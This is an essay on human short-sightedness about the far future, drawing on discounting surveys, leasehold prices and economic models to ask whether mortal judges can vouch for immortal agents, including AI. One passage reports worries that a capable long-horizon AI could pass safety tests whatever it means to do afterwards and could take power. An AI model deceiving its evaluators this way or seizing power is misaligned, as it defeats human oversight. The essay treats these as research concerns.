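# Human short-sightedness about the far future and the safety of long-lived or immortal agents

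## The argument and the ideas it needs

People give little weight to events centuries ahead and predict them badly. The harm usually falls on people not yet born. This short-sightedness becomes a safety problem when someone has to decide how much power to give to an agent that does not age. That agent might be an artificial intelligence that its operators can keep running and copying indefinitely, or a person whom medicine has kept alive far longer than is now possible. Several fields bear on this decision. Economists and psychologists study how people discount outcomes, which means valuing them less the later they come. Computer scientists study how far ahead an artificial agent plans, and philosophers ask whether anyone can judge the very long-run consequences of an act.

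A judge who will live for eighty years must say whether an agent is safe when it may act for a million years, about three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Even if she watched the agent constantly from her birth to her death, she would see only 0.008% of its career. This leaves her short of evidence, though it does not show that the agent is dangerous. The dispute is over how the shortage of evidence should affect her verdict.

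### Four premises

The argument for worrying runs as follows:

1. People barely weigh, and barely foresee, outcomes more than a few decades away.
2. Our evidence that human beings deserve trust comes from people who were weak, who were going to die, and whom other people could check.
3. An immortal and powerful agent lacks those limits.
4. So that evidence may not transfer to such an agent, and the judge cannot fill the gap by checking the late consequences of its acts directly.

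If all four hold, the judge has no good grounds for calling the agent safe. This conclusion is weaker than "the agent is dangerous", but the two are easy to confuse.

The core of the argument is that the evidence for people's good behaviour comes only from ordinary human conditions. Someone who has kept her promises for forty years has done so with modest means, among neighbours and courts, and knowing that she would die. Her record may not show how she would act in very different conditions. Machine-learning engineers call this kind of problem distributional shift, in which a system that does well on the kind of case it learned from can fail on cases unlike them. A million years of great power is very unlike anything in the human record. The worry applies directly to a person with an extended life, and indirectly to an AI, because its developers use human judgements as their standard of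 good behaviour. If those judgements are sound only in familiar conditions, an AI that follows them faithfully can still go wrong in unfamiliar ones.

A critic can deny any of the premises. The claim that people barely weigh the far future depends on how steeply they discount and, even more, on the shape of the discounting curve. The claim about weak and mortal people overlooks the rulers who held nearly unchecked power for decades, so the record of powerful humans is not empty. (That reply gives little comfort, since the record is not a good one, and all of those rulers were still mortal.)

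The claim that an immortal agent lacks the usual limits combines immortality with power. Not ageing removes only one limit. An immortal clerk whose accounts are visible to a thousand immortal colleagues is about as constrained as a mortal clerk. Most of the danger in the premise may come from the assumption that the agent is powerful, in which case immortality adds to the danger only if it helps the agent gain or keep power.

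The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives reasons for and against expecting good behaviour to transfer in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. Image classifiers work very differently from human vision, and some doctored pictures that would fool no person fool them. Yet they can be reliable enough for real use, even on inputs unlike their training data, and Carlsmith thinks the same might hold for AI systems with strange motives. But he thinks it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to keep a smarter-than-human system from taking power when it has the option. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) hold that tests are unlikely to uncover dangerous tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent that plans over long periods, and they would bar developers from building one. Tests might fail because an agent that can plan past the end of a test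 has a reason to pass it, whatever it means to do afterwards. Their worry is about long-term planning, though, which an agent can do without having a long life.

### Three kinds of myopia

Writers on this subject use "myopia" or "short-termism" for at least three different failings. People may care little about the far future, they may fail to predict it, and institutions may give nobody a reason to attend to it. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), divide the causes of political short-termism in nearly the same way, into motivational, epistemic and institutional ones.

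John and MacAskill's list of motives starts with pure time preference, which means caring less about an outcome only because it comes later, not because it is uncertain. They add self-interest and loyalty to family and friends, both of which favour people alive now, and procrastination. The causes they list under knowledge are uncertainty about cause and effect, the future state of the world, what future people will want, and whether later governments will keep today's commitments. It is rational to give less weight to a benefit because it may never arrive. Other failures of foresight are irrational, such as reacting to vivid risks while ignoring dry statistics, or assuming that the next event will resemble the last. Voters and officials can observe past performance but know little about future conditions, so many of them fall back on policies that worked recently. John and MacAskill suggest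 that some officials may have judged the new coronavirus by the earlier outbreaks of SARS and MERS when they should have used its own rates of spread and death. The institutional causes are that elections reward politicians for quick, visible benefits and for putting off the costs, budget estimates stop within a decade, and governments have few ways to bind themselves to past promises.

A judge can have one of these failings without the others, and each affects her decision differently. If she cares as much about the year 500,000 as about next year, she still cannot say what the agent's present choices will have led to by then. If she has a perfect forecast but cares only about her own century, she will knowingly approve an agent whose harm comes after it. A judge with both foresight and concern may still have an incentive to approve an unsafe agent, if she sits on a board that reviews her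 work every two years and rewards her for approvals.

The remedies differ as well. People at least know how to try building better institutions. John and MacAskill propose government research institutes on long-term trends, permanent assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who would speak for future generations, and a duty to assess what a law will do beyond the usual two to four years. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long Views Are Coming* (2018), argues that weak incentives make prediction worse than it has to be. A failed five-year plan can ruin the planner's career, but someone who writes a fifty-year plan can make a comfortable living from it and retire before anyone learns whether it worked. He proposes prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, to hold forecasters accountable. These might help with fifty-year forecasts, but nobody who bet on a million-year forecast would be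 alive to collect, except perhaps the agent.

Human short-sightedness suggests that people are poor judges of a far-sighted agent, but Hanson also takes it as a reason to think they badly need one. He thinks the biggest problem in the world today is the failure to take a long view. He expects competition eventually to favour firms, nations or other units that can plan over long periods, and he would welcome their dominance. If ordinary humans cannot learn to plan this way, he is willing to consider organisations released from tight human control and selected for long views, though he admits that this gives him pause.

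### Not ageing, not dying and planning ahead

An immortal agent here means one that does not age and has no fixed lifespan but can still be destroyed. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes this condition from necessary immortality, in which a being continues forever whether it wants to or not. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that human values such as safety, health and achievement lose much of their meaning in a life that cannot end. Danaher points out that this argument applies to necessary immortality, which few advocates of life extension want. The distinction matters even more for safety, because people can threaten, deter and, as a last resort, stop a being that they can destroy.

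How long such a being would last depends on its hazard rate, the chance per year that something ends it, given that it has lasted so far. The textbook chapter *Basic facts of aging* begins with imaginary organisms that do not age. Their hazard is the same at every age, so their numbers shrink exponentially. In people, the hazard is about 3 in 10,000 a year in early adulthood, mostly from accidents, suicide and homicide, and it doubles roughly every eight years from the age of thirty. A cure for ageing would stop the doubling but not the accidents. According to Discover's *If You Never Aged, How Long Would You Live?* (2007), American adults have a 1-in-1,743 chance of a fatal accident each year, which would give an average life of 1,743 years if nothing else killed them. At a nine-year-old's accident risk, about 1 in 10,000 a year, the average would be about 10,000 years.

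That is a very long life, but it is far short of a million years. At the nine-year-old's rate, the chance of lasting a million years is e^(-100), or about 4 in 10^44. An agent would need a hazard rate of about 1 in 1.4 million a year to have an even chance. No human body comes close to that rate, but software with copies in many places might, as long as no single event can reach all the copies. The million-year version of the problem is therefore mainly about artificial agents, while an unageing person with ordinary luck raises it on a scale of thousands of years.

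How long an agent lives is also different from how far ahead it plans. An agent's effective horizon is roughly how far ahead outcomes still influence its choices. A common rule of thumb sets it at one divided by the discount rate, which is the rate at which the agent gives outcomes less weight the further off they are. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives the example of an artificial agent that multiplies the value of a reward by 0.95 for every step of delay. Such an agent plans no more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, even if it runs forever. Hanson likewise doubts that longer lives would lead people to take a longer view, and writes that "even immortals can prioritize the short run". Mortals can also plan far beyond their own lifetimes, as when a founder writes a charter meant to bind a college for centuries.

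The judge has a different reason to fear each property. An agent with a long horizon may make plans whose purpose she cannot see. An agent with a long life and a short horizon makes no such plans, but it can repeat the same careless choice for thousands of years while the damage accumulates.

### Two curves

Economists use a discount function to describe how people weigh the future. It gives the weight of an outcome t years away as a fraction of its weight today. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) sets out the two standard forms. Exponential discounting uses a constant yearly rate r, so the weight after t years is e^(-rt). (The same formula gives the chance of surviving t years at a constant hazard rate r, which is one link between discounting and death.) Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and then flattens, with a weight of 1/(1 +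 kt), where a larger k makes the early drop steeper.

Suppose an agent's decision today will cause a disaster that kills a million people, and only the date is uncertain. The table shows how much weight a judge gives the disaster, as a fraction of the weight it would have if it happened today, under exponential discounting at 1% a year and hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05. Both values are illustrative, chosen to show the shapes of the two discount curves.

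| Years until the disaster | Exponential, r = 0.01 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.000045 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^-44 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^-4343 | 0.00002 |

The hyperbolic judge is the more short-sighted of the two for about the first 266 years, and the exponential judge is after that. At a thousand years, the exponential judge treats the million deaths as equal to 45 deaths today, while the hyperbolic judge treats them as equal to nearly 20,000. At a million years, the hyperbolic judge still treats them as equal to 20 deaths today, but the exponential judge gives them almost no weight. This would be true of a far larger disaster too. Even if each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a human life, the exponential judge would give the loss of them all a weight too small to notice.

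The reason is that exponential discounting takes off the same 1% every year, while the hyperbolic rate falls over time. At year t the hyperbolic rate is k/(1 + kt), which starts at 5%, drops below 1% within a century and is about 0.0001% after a million years. If the agent does the same amount of good or harm in each of a million years, the hyperbolic judge places nearly two thirds of the total weight on the years after the first thousand, and the exponential judge places 0.005% there. So the claim that people barely weigh the far future can be almost exactly true or quite misleading, depending on the curve, and a study that tracks people's choices over a few decades may not show which curve fits.

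Uncertainty about the discount rate can matter as much as the rate itself. Anchugina and her co-authors start from the economist Martin Weitzman's result that someone who discounts exponentially but is unsure of the rate, and who averages the possible weights, should treat the very distant future as if the lowest possible rate were correct. If rates of 1%, 2% and 3% are equally likely, the combined rate falls towards 1% as the time horizon grows. Even a 1% rate leaves an outcome a million years away with almost no weight. But if there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the right rate is zero, that outcome keeps a hundredth of its full weight, five hundred times what the hyperbolic judge in the table gives it.

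Hyperbolic discounting has its own defect, time inconsistency, which means that a preference between two future outcomes can reverse merely because time passes. Suppose a safeguard on the agent will cost 100 units in fifty years and prevent a loss of 140 units ten years after that. Today, with k = 0.05, the judge gives the cost a weight of 29 and the loss a weight of 35, so she plans to pay. After fifty years, the cost has a weight of 100 and the loss, still ten years off, has a weight of 93. She cancels the safeguard, though she has learned nothing new about the agent. A judge who discounted at a steady 1% would still have paid for the safeguard at that point.

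## How much weight people give to the distant future

Those discount rates were only illustrations. To learn what rates people really use, economists have mostly asked them to choose between saving some lives now and saving more lives later. Lives suit the purpose better than money does. Someone who prefers $100 today to $200 in ten years may simply plan to invest the $100, but a life saved today earns no interest. (A few people in the study below disagreed, and said that saving lives now means more lives in the future.)

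### Lives now or lives later

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) used three telephone polls from 1990 and 1991. In a typical version, the interviewer said that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now, and that the government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. One would save 100 lives now and the other would save 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question usually raised the number of future lives for people who had chosen to save lives now, and lowered it for people who had chosen to save lives later. Other households considered delays of 5, 10, 50 or 100 years. The paper gives the total as 3,000 households, but the polls it describes add up to about 2,560.

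The table gives the median respondent's views. The last column, calculated from the second, is the yearly rate between one delay and the next.

| Delay in years | Future lives equal to one life today | Average yearly rate over the whole delay | Yearly rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
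| 100 | 44 | 3.8% | 2.8% |

Someone with the median view would accept an agent that saved one life this year at the cost of ten lives in fifty years.

The average rate falls so far that Cropper and colleagues rejected exponential discounting, which requires a constant rate. But most of the fall comes in the first five years. People seem to treat the present as special and then to discount at a fairly moderate pace, between 2% and 3% a year once the delay passes 25 years. (Small movements in the last column may mean nothing, since the figures for different delays come from different polls.)

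A hyperbolic curve with k = 0.2 exactly matches the median answers at ten years (3 lives), twenty-five years (6) and fifty years (11). At a hundred years it predicts 21 lives, but the median respondent asked for 44. So the curve describes people's behaviour over decades, but it may overstate how much weight they give to lives a century away.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. Forty-seven percent chose to save 100 lives today rather than 7,000 lives in a century. About 10% would save people in the future even when that meant saving fewer people.

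Some of the people who chose the present rejected the premise that they had to trade present lives against future ones. *Discounting Human Lives* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1991), an earlier report on two of the polls, found that about 44% of the Washington sample chose the present whether the other programme would save 1,000 people in fifty years or 15,000. A discount rate can hardly explain that, because people who value a future life at a fixed fraction of a present one should start to switch as the number of future lives saved grows. In the Maryland poll, 47% of those who chose the present both times said that lives in the future "will be saved some other way". They expected better technology to rescue the later victims.

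Leaving out these optimists lowers the estimates. If the rate falls in a straight line over time, the full sample has a mean rate of 8.7% today, 5.2% in fifty years and 1.7% in a hundred. Without the optimists, the figures are 7%, 3.5% and zero. The zero is partly a product of the method, since a falling straight line has to reach zero eventually. Still, much of what looks like indifference to future lives is a forecast about them. Someone who approves an immortal agent because she assumes later generations will repair whatever it breaks may care about those generations as much as anyone does. If she is mistaken, the mistake is in her prediction, and a better argument about what they could repair might change her mind.

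Self-interest seems to explain less than one might expect. In the national poll, 40% of respondents said they had thought about how the programmes would affect them or their families, but these respondents were not significantly more likely to choose the present. Older people did discount more, with each extra decade of age adding about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly rate at delays of 25 years or longer. Having children under 18 at home added about 1.5 points, perhaps because parents most want to protect their children while they are young. Income and education made no difference to how people discounted lives.

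### Dates and generations

Frederick (2003), in *Measuring intergenerational time preference*, suspected that people's answers were a product of how the questions were worded. He gave 401 people several differently worded questions about present and future lives, and the implied discount rates varied widely. Under many of the wordings, people showed no preference for present generations over future ones. He explains that a question can bring some considerations to mind, such as uncertainty about the future, and obscure others.

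One of his questions asked respondents to choose between saving 300 lives in their own generation and saving 100 in each of three generations: their own, their children's and their grandchildren's. According to Graham, Bland and Cookson (2017), in *Do people favour policies that protect future generations?*, 80% chose the equal split. Both programmes save 300 people, so anyone who gave later generations even slightly less weight, and cared only about the weighted total, would have chosen to save all 300 in their own generation. It is unclear from this question whether those who chose the equal split did not discount later generations at all or liked equal shares enough to outweigh the discount.

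Graham and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in a much larger survey. Between 2013 and 2015, interviewers put questions of this kind to nearly 10,000 British adults, face to face. In the first version, people chose among three health policies that cost the same:

- one that would save 3 million lives in their own generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's
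- one that would save nobody in their own generation and 3 million in each of the next two
- one that would save 2 million in each generation.

Only 13% of respondents chose the policy that favoured their own generation, and 54% chose equal shares. The researchers worried that people chose the equal split only because it looked fair, so they replaced it with a policy that would save 1 million, then 2 million, then 3 million. The new policy drew similar support, at 51%, and fewer than one in four respondents favoured their own generation.

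They then asked about preventing floods, in case mentioning grandchildren's lives had stirred people's emotions. Respondents were somewhat more selfish on this question. About 30% chose the policy that would prevent most floods in their own generation, and 40% chose the one with equal or rising benefits.

In the second version, most people preferred to put more of the benefit later, which implies a negative discount rate if taken at face value. There are good reasons to be sceptical. Respondents gave up nothing by being generous, and an interviewer was listening. Many members of their grandchildren's generation were already alive. The question gave no dates for the rescues, only that each policy would start the next year and run for thirty years. Respondents could therefore imagine that all the lives would be saved within that period and that the three generations differed only in age. If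 so, they may have been expressing a preference for saving the young. Cropper and colleagues had found a strong preference of that kind, with the median respondent counting one 20-year-old as equal to about seven 60-year-olds.

The psychologist Gretchen Chapman ran three experiments to separate the effect of delay from the effect of which generation receives the outcome (*Time preferences for the very long term*, 2001). People used lower yearly discount rates for delays of 30 to 900 years than for delays of 1 to 30 years. When the delay was the same, they discounted outcomes for future generations about as much as outcomes for the present one. It also made little difference whether the programme saved lives, improved health or paid money, or whether the people it saved were close to the respondent or distant.

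If Chapman is right, people give less weight to later dates but have no separate bias against people not yet born. That would partly explain the conflict between the American and British results, since Cropper and colleagues gave their respondents dates and Graham and colleagues gave theirs generations. It would also mean that a judge's verdict on a long-lived agent could depend on how someone describes the harm. She may give less weight to a disaster "in 75 years" than to one that strikes "your grandchildren's generation", even if the victims are the same people.

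Answers to questions about money are just as sensitive to wording. People asked what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today gave a median answer of $10,000, which implies a discount rate of about 15% a year. Others, asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, gave a median answer of $50, which implies about 2%. Carson and Roth Tran (2009), in *Discounting Behavior and Environmental Decisions*, describe a review of 42 studies since 1978 in which the range of estimates had not narrowed over time. This is probably because nobody had isolated pure time preference from the other things that affect such choices, including doubt about whether a promised payment will arrive.

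### Five hundred years, fifty generations

Few surveys cover more than the next century. For *How do you value lives in the far future versus lives today?* (2019), SoGive, a group that analyses charities, asked roughly 500 people whether they would rather save one person now or various numbers of people 500 years from now. When the number was 1,000, 18% still chose the one person today, and these respondents tended to be older.

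That share is remarkably small compared with the earlier American figures. In the Maryland poll, 47% of people refused to exchange one life today for 70 lives in a century. At a constant discount rate, anyone who refuses that exchange should also refuse 1,000 lives in five centuries, or even a billion. The samples and questions differed, so the comparison is loose. But if the other 82% of SoGive's respondents preferred the 1,000 lives, their discount rates over the five centuries averaged less than 1.4% a year, well below the rates people reveal over decades.

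It is unclear whether people can picture such a delay. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, a longer account of the same study, describes interviews in which people struggled with abstract questions about the value of future lives and asked for more information. They found it much easier to choose between one life and many. The account also remarks that 500 years from now "doesn't feel any different" from 1,000 or 5,000. If so, people asked about the year 2500 may be answering about the far future in general, with little regard to the number of years. This would produce a very low discount rate at long delays even if no one had decided that a life in 5,000 years matters almost as much as a life in 500.

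Surveys can also ask which future people deserve moral concern, without asking how much they deserve. The Conversation (2026) describes two surveys of 1,000 American adults in total. One group gave their own views on how many future generations society and elected officials should keep in mind, and the other guessed the views of the average American. The researchers also asked how far into the future people still deserve moral concern. According to the version of the article in the Miami Herald, they listed the present generation and the next fifty, at 25 years each, and participants marked those inside their "moral circle". The list covers 1,250 years into the future, further than almost any other survey.

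Answers of this kind do not yield a discount rate, because a woman who includes the fiftieth generation in her circle might still save one person today rather than a thousand people then. Concern might also stop entirely at some generation, which neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting allows, since under both the weight of a future life shrinks but never reaches zero. Someone whose concern stops at the tenth generation gives no weight to anything that happens after 250 years, however many people die.

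Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) write that recent research suggests people's moral attitudes and willingness to help typically favour people alive now. Most of the evidence on future lives is hypothetical, though, and people may be more generous on a questionnaire than with their own money. *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity* (Freitas-Groff and Makkar, 2024) sets out a design that removes part of this problem. Respondents decide how many meals for homeless people and how much clean water a donor will provide now or in twenty years, and the donations are real. Twenty years is about as far as a design like this can comfortably go, because respondents have to trust that the later donations will be delivered.

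### The price of a 999-year lease

House prices contain some evidence about much longer periods. In the United Kingdom and Singapore, a buyer can own a home permanently, as a freehold, or for a fixed term, as a leasehold. New leases run from 99 to 999 years, and when a lease ends, the home returns to the freeholder. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2015) compared the prices of similar homes sold as freeholds and as leaseholds. The gap between the two prices is what buyers will pay today for the use of the home after the lease ends.

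That gap implies a discount rate. If rents grow by g a year and buyers discount future rents at a rate r, the rents after year T make up a fraction e^(-(r - g)T) of the freehold's value. If a 100-year lease sells for 15% less than a freehold, r - g must be about 1.9%. With rents growing by 0.7% a year, r is 2.6%. If buyers discounted at 6% instead, the gap would be only about half a per cent, which few of them would notice.

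Giglio and his co-authors found that 100-year leaseholds sold for over 10% less than equivalent freeholds, and concluded that buyers discount housing income a century away at less than 2.6% a year. That rate is lower than most surveys find, which might suggest that home buyers care a good deal about the 22nd century.

People who pay extra for a freehold need not care about the distant future at all. A buyer who expects to move in ten years will pay extra because the next buyer will too, and no owner in the chain has to think further ahead than the next sale. Even if everyone were indifferent to what happens after their death, freeholds could still be expensive, as long as people expected the housing market to outlive them. The price reflects the return people require on this kind of asset, given its risks and the other things they could do with their money. It doesn't measure how much they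 value a stranger's life in 2120, which nobody can resell.

We can learn less from the very longest leases than their length suggests. With r - g at 1.9%, a 999-year lease should sell for about six billionths less than a freehold, which is a fraction of a penny on a £300,000 house. In a later paper, the same economists found no detectable difference between freeholds and leases with more than 700 years to run, as one would expect at almost any ordinary discount rate. The hyperbolic curve also cannot describe the housing market over unlimited time. If rents never fell and buyers weighted them by 1/(1 + kt) for ever, the weights would add up without limit and every freehold would have an infinite price.

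### What the experts recommend

Governments that plan for centuries have to choose a discount rate, so economists have argued for decades about which one is right. Much of the argument uses a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, which Carson and Roth Tran set out as

r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the whole discount rate, which applies to money. The first part, δ, is pure time preference. The second part, ηg, reflects growth, where g is how fast consumption rises and η measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. If our descendants are ten times as rich as we are, an extra pound will do less for them than for us, even if we care about them just as much.

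The difference matters when judging an immortal agent, because economic growth is no reason to discount deaths. Being rich does not make a person's death in the year 3000 a smaller loss to them. An evaluator who applied the whole rate from a government manual to lives would be giving the victims' deaths less weight because the victims were expected to be rich. The evaluator should use only δ, perhaps with an allowance for the chance that nobody will be left to harm.

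Two well-known positions on climate change differ mainly over δ. Nicholas Stern, who led a climate review for the British government, set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, for a total discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, in much of his work with Joseph Boyer, used 3% for δ alone. A life in a hundred years counts for about a twentieth of a life today at 3%, and about nine tenths at 0.1%. A life in a thousand years counts for about one ten-trillionth at 3%, and a little over a third at 0.1%.

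Stern included his figure only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, for instance because an asteroid hits the Earth. He otherwise saw no reason to give future people less weight. Yet even this tiny rate reduces the weight of people a million years from now to about 10^-434. Economists who favour higher rates reply that a zero rate is too demanding. Carson and Roth Tran point out that it would require us to care as much about someone a million years from now as about people today. It would also imply that the present generation and every later one should live at subsistence level and invest the rest.

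Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists which whole-number discount rate they would use for a long-term project. Their answers averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of 3%. He then averaged the weights those rates give to each future year. According to Carson and Roth Tran, the result is roughly a 4% rate for the first five years, 3% up to year 25, 2% up to year 75, 1% up to year 300, and close to zero after that. Averaging the weights is enough to produce a falling rate, even if hardly any of the economists recommended one.

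Over a million years, it matters a great deal how close to zero the rate gets. If the rate were exactly zero after year 300, an outcome a million years away would keep nearly 2% of its present weight. Weitzman fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to the survey answers. With a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3%, the average weight after t years is (1 + 0.0225t)^(-1.78), which is about 2 in 100 million after a million years. These two readings of the same survey would hardly differ for someone planning a dam, but they differ by a factor of about a million for an immortal agent looking a million years ahead.

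Weitzman asked only for the whole discount rate. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman, Groom and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on both the whole rate and its parts. The median whole rate was 2%, but the median pure time preference was only 0.5%, and the most common answer for it was zero. Most of the rate these experts recommend therefore reflects growth and returns on investment rather than caring less about later people. Some of the same researchers later surveyed philosophers in *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons* (2023).

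Zero in the expert survey and 3.8% in the public one don't contradict each other, because the experts were saying what governments ought to do and the public was saying what it would choose. But the judge's decision depends on which group she follows and, if she acts for the public, on how she combines their views. Under a majority vote, the median person decides, and that person counts a life in a hundred years as a forty-fourth of a life today. If the judge averages everyone's weights, as Weitzman did, the most patient people gain influence as the delay grows. The 10% of Cropper's respondents who would rather save fewer people later than more people now could then decide how much the year 3000 counts.

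### Past the first century

There is plenty of evidence about how people weigh the first few decades, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The median person values a life fifty years from now at about a tenth of a life today when the question includes dates, but most people do not discount future lives at all when it mentions only generations. The claim that people barely weigh anything more than a few decades away is therefore too strong as a description of their stated values.

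Between about 50 and 150 years ahead, several methods give annual discount rates of a few per cent or less. The answers that Cropper and colleagues collected imply 2.8% a year between year 50 and year 100. Carson and Roth Tran mention two surveys of what people would pay for environmental programmes. In one, people offered about 40% less for a forest programme if its effects came in 150 years than if they came in 60, which works out at under 1% a year. The other compared an ecosystem that would take 50 years to recover naturally with one that would take 150, and implied about 2% a year. The leasehold figure is similar. These rates agree only roughly, and partly by accident, since lives, forests and flats are different things and the housing figure measures a return on money.

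Anything beyond that depends on how we extend the curve. The next table extends the answers of Cropper's median respondent in two ways. The hyperbolic column uses k = 0.2, which fitted those answers up to fifty years. The exponential column starts from the 44 lives at year 100 and continues at the 2.8% rate of the previous fifty years.

| Years from now | Lives equal to one life today, hyperbolic | Lives equal to one life today, exponential |
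|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 44 |
| 500 | 101 | 2.9 million |
| 1,000 | 201 | 3 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 200,001 | about 10^12,042 |

The SoGive survey offers a rough check at 500 years. If most of its respondents preferred 1,000 lives in 500 years to one life today, the median respondent must consider fewer than 1,000 of those future lives equal to one life today. That number is compatible with the hyperbolic column but thousands of times too low for the exponential one. Chapman also found lower discount rates for delays of 30 to 900 years than for shorter delays. The evidence is very thin, but the best guess is that people's concern falls more slowly as the delay grows, so they give lives several centuries away far more weight than a constant rate would allow.

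An immortal agent could act for a million years, but there is almost no evidence of how much weight people give to a future that distant. Every survey has asked about periods at least several hundred times shorter. If people really cannot feel the difference between 500 years and 5,000, they may not have a stable preference about the year one million for a survey to measure.

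## Why people discount, and what would remain without death

All of these survey answers come from people who expect to die within a few decades. If that expectation is the main reason they discount the future, a cure for ageing would remove most of their short-sightedness. But people may also discount because they inherited the tendency, because the future is uncertain or hard to imagine, or because their institutions reward quick results, and most of these causes would remain after a cure.

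### What death adds to the discount rate

A selfish person has a simple reason to discount: a reward that arrives after her death is worth nothing to her. Suppose she has a constant chance m of dying each year, so that her chance of being alive after t years is e^(-mt). Suppose she also has a pure time preference p (the δ of Ramsey's formula), so that she gives a certain reward t years away a weight of e^(-pt). A reward that she receives only if she is still alive then has the weight

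e^(-pt) × e^(-mt) = e^(-(p + m)t).

Her total discount rate is p + m, and her effective horizon is 1/(p + m). (A constant m suits people who do not age, though not people today.)

If p = 1% and m = 2%, her life expectancy is 50 years, the total rate is 3%, and her horizon is about 33 years. If medicine then ends ageing and m falls to 0.07%, her life expectancy rises 28-fold, to about 1,400 years. But the total rate only falls to 1.07%, so her horizon grows less than threefold, to about 93 years. The table gives her horizon in years for other values of p.

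| Pure time preference | Chance of death 2% a year | Chance of death 0.07% a year | No death at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,400 | unlimited |
| 0.1% | 48 | 590 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 33 | 93 | 100 |
| 3% | 20 | 33 | 33 |

Ending ageing would therefore not be enough to give people a million-year view, because p and m would have to add up to about one in a million, and medicine can lower only m.

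The figure of 0.07% comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which reports that healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying each year. If those rates stayed constant for life, life expectancy would be 2,000 and 1,250 years respectively. With p at 1%, the horizon is between 93 and 95 years across that range, so the exact death rate hardly matters here.

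The formula covers only rewards that a person must be alive to enjoy. If she cares about strangers who will be living in 2300, her own death is no reason to care less about them. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers someone who values her descendants' consumption as much as her own. If a birth replaces every death, m drops out of her discount rate, because somebody in the family will be there to benefit. A mortal who cares this much about her descendants looks further ahead than a selfish person who never ages.

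A longer life would extend people's self-interest further ahead, perhaps without changing their concern for others. That could still help protect the future, since someone who expects to be alive in 2500 has a selfish reason not to ruin the world of that time.

### How much risk a mortal should accept

Bostrom uses similar arithmetic to ask how much risk people should accept to get superintelligence, assuming it would cure ageing if it went well. In his example, the average person would live another 40 years without it and 1,400 with it. If launching it today carries a chance x that everyone dies at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 - x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

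Discounting lowers this limit a great deal, because most of the extra years are centuries away while the risk of dying is immediate. With a yearly chance of death m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, the highest acceptable risk becomes

1 - (m₁ + p)/(m₀ + p).

The next table applies this formula to Bostrom's lifespans, first without discounting and then at the rates he calls low (1.5%) and medium (3%). The last column assumes that life after a successful launch is also twice as good.

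| Pure time preference | Highest acceptable risk, same quality of life | Highest acceptable risk, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% |

Much of the willingness to gamble comes from being close to death. At a 3% discount rate and with no change in quality of life, someone with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 76%, compared with 34% for someone with sixty years left. If medicine had already ended ageing by other means, a launch would add no years (m₀ = m₁). The limit would then be zero if quality of life stayed the same and 50% if it doubled, whatever the discount rate.

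People can also wait for the technology to become safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best wait is about nine years with no discounting and about eleven with a 3% discount rate. Discounting usually lengthens the best wait, but can shorten it if life after the launch would be much better, because an impatient person dislikes putting off the improvement.

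In a more detailed model, Bostrom lets mortality fall to 1 in 1,400 a year just as the technology becomes available. At a 3% discount rate, this lengthens the best delay only moderately, partly because he assumes that most safety progress comes soon after researchers have a working system to study. At 1.5% the delay grows more, especially where the risk is still high after those early gains. He also warns that people who discount hyperbolically might never launch, because they could decide on every launch date that it is too soon.

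His percentages are a poor guide to what a society should accept. He counts only the interests of people already alive, giving no weight to the loss of every later generation, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The simplest version of the model also just adds up years of life. Under that version, killing 97% of people at random would be justified if the survivors could then live slightly longer than 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. The model does show that people who are about to die have a selfish reason to trust a powerful agent too soon, and that a cure for ageing would remove much of that reason.

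### Preferences inherited from ancestors who aged

People may prefer earlier rewards because that preference helped their ancestors leave descendants. If so, a treatment that stopped ageing would not remove the preference.

Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, explain why, in the simplest evolutionary model, natural selection should favour discounting at the rate of mortality plus the rate of population growth. Growth matters because a child born now can have children of her own while a slower family is still waiting for its first. The economists see signs of mortality's effect in other species. Predators kill fewer birds than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size, and birds invest more in maintaining their bodies and raising their young.

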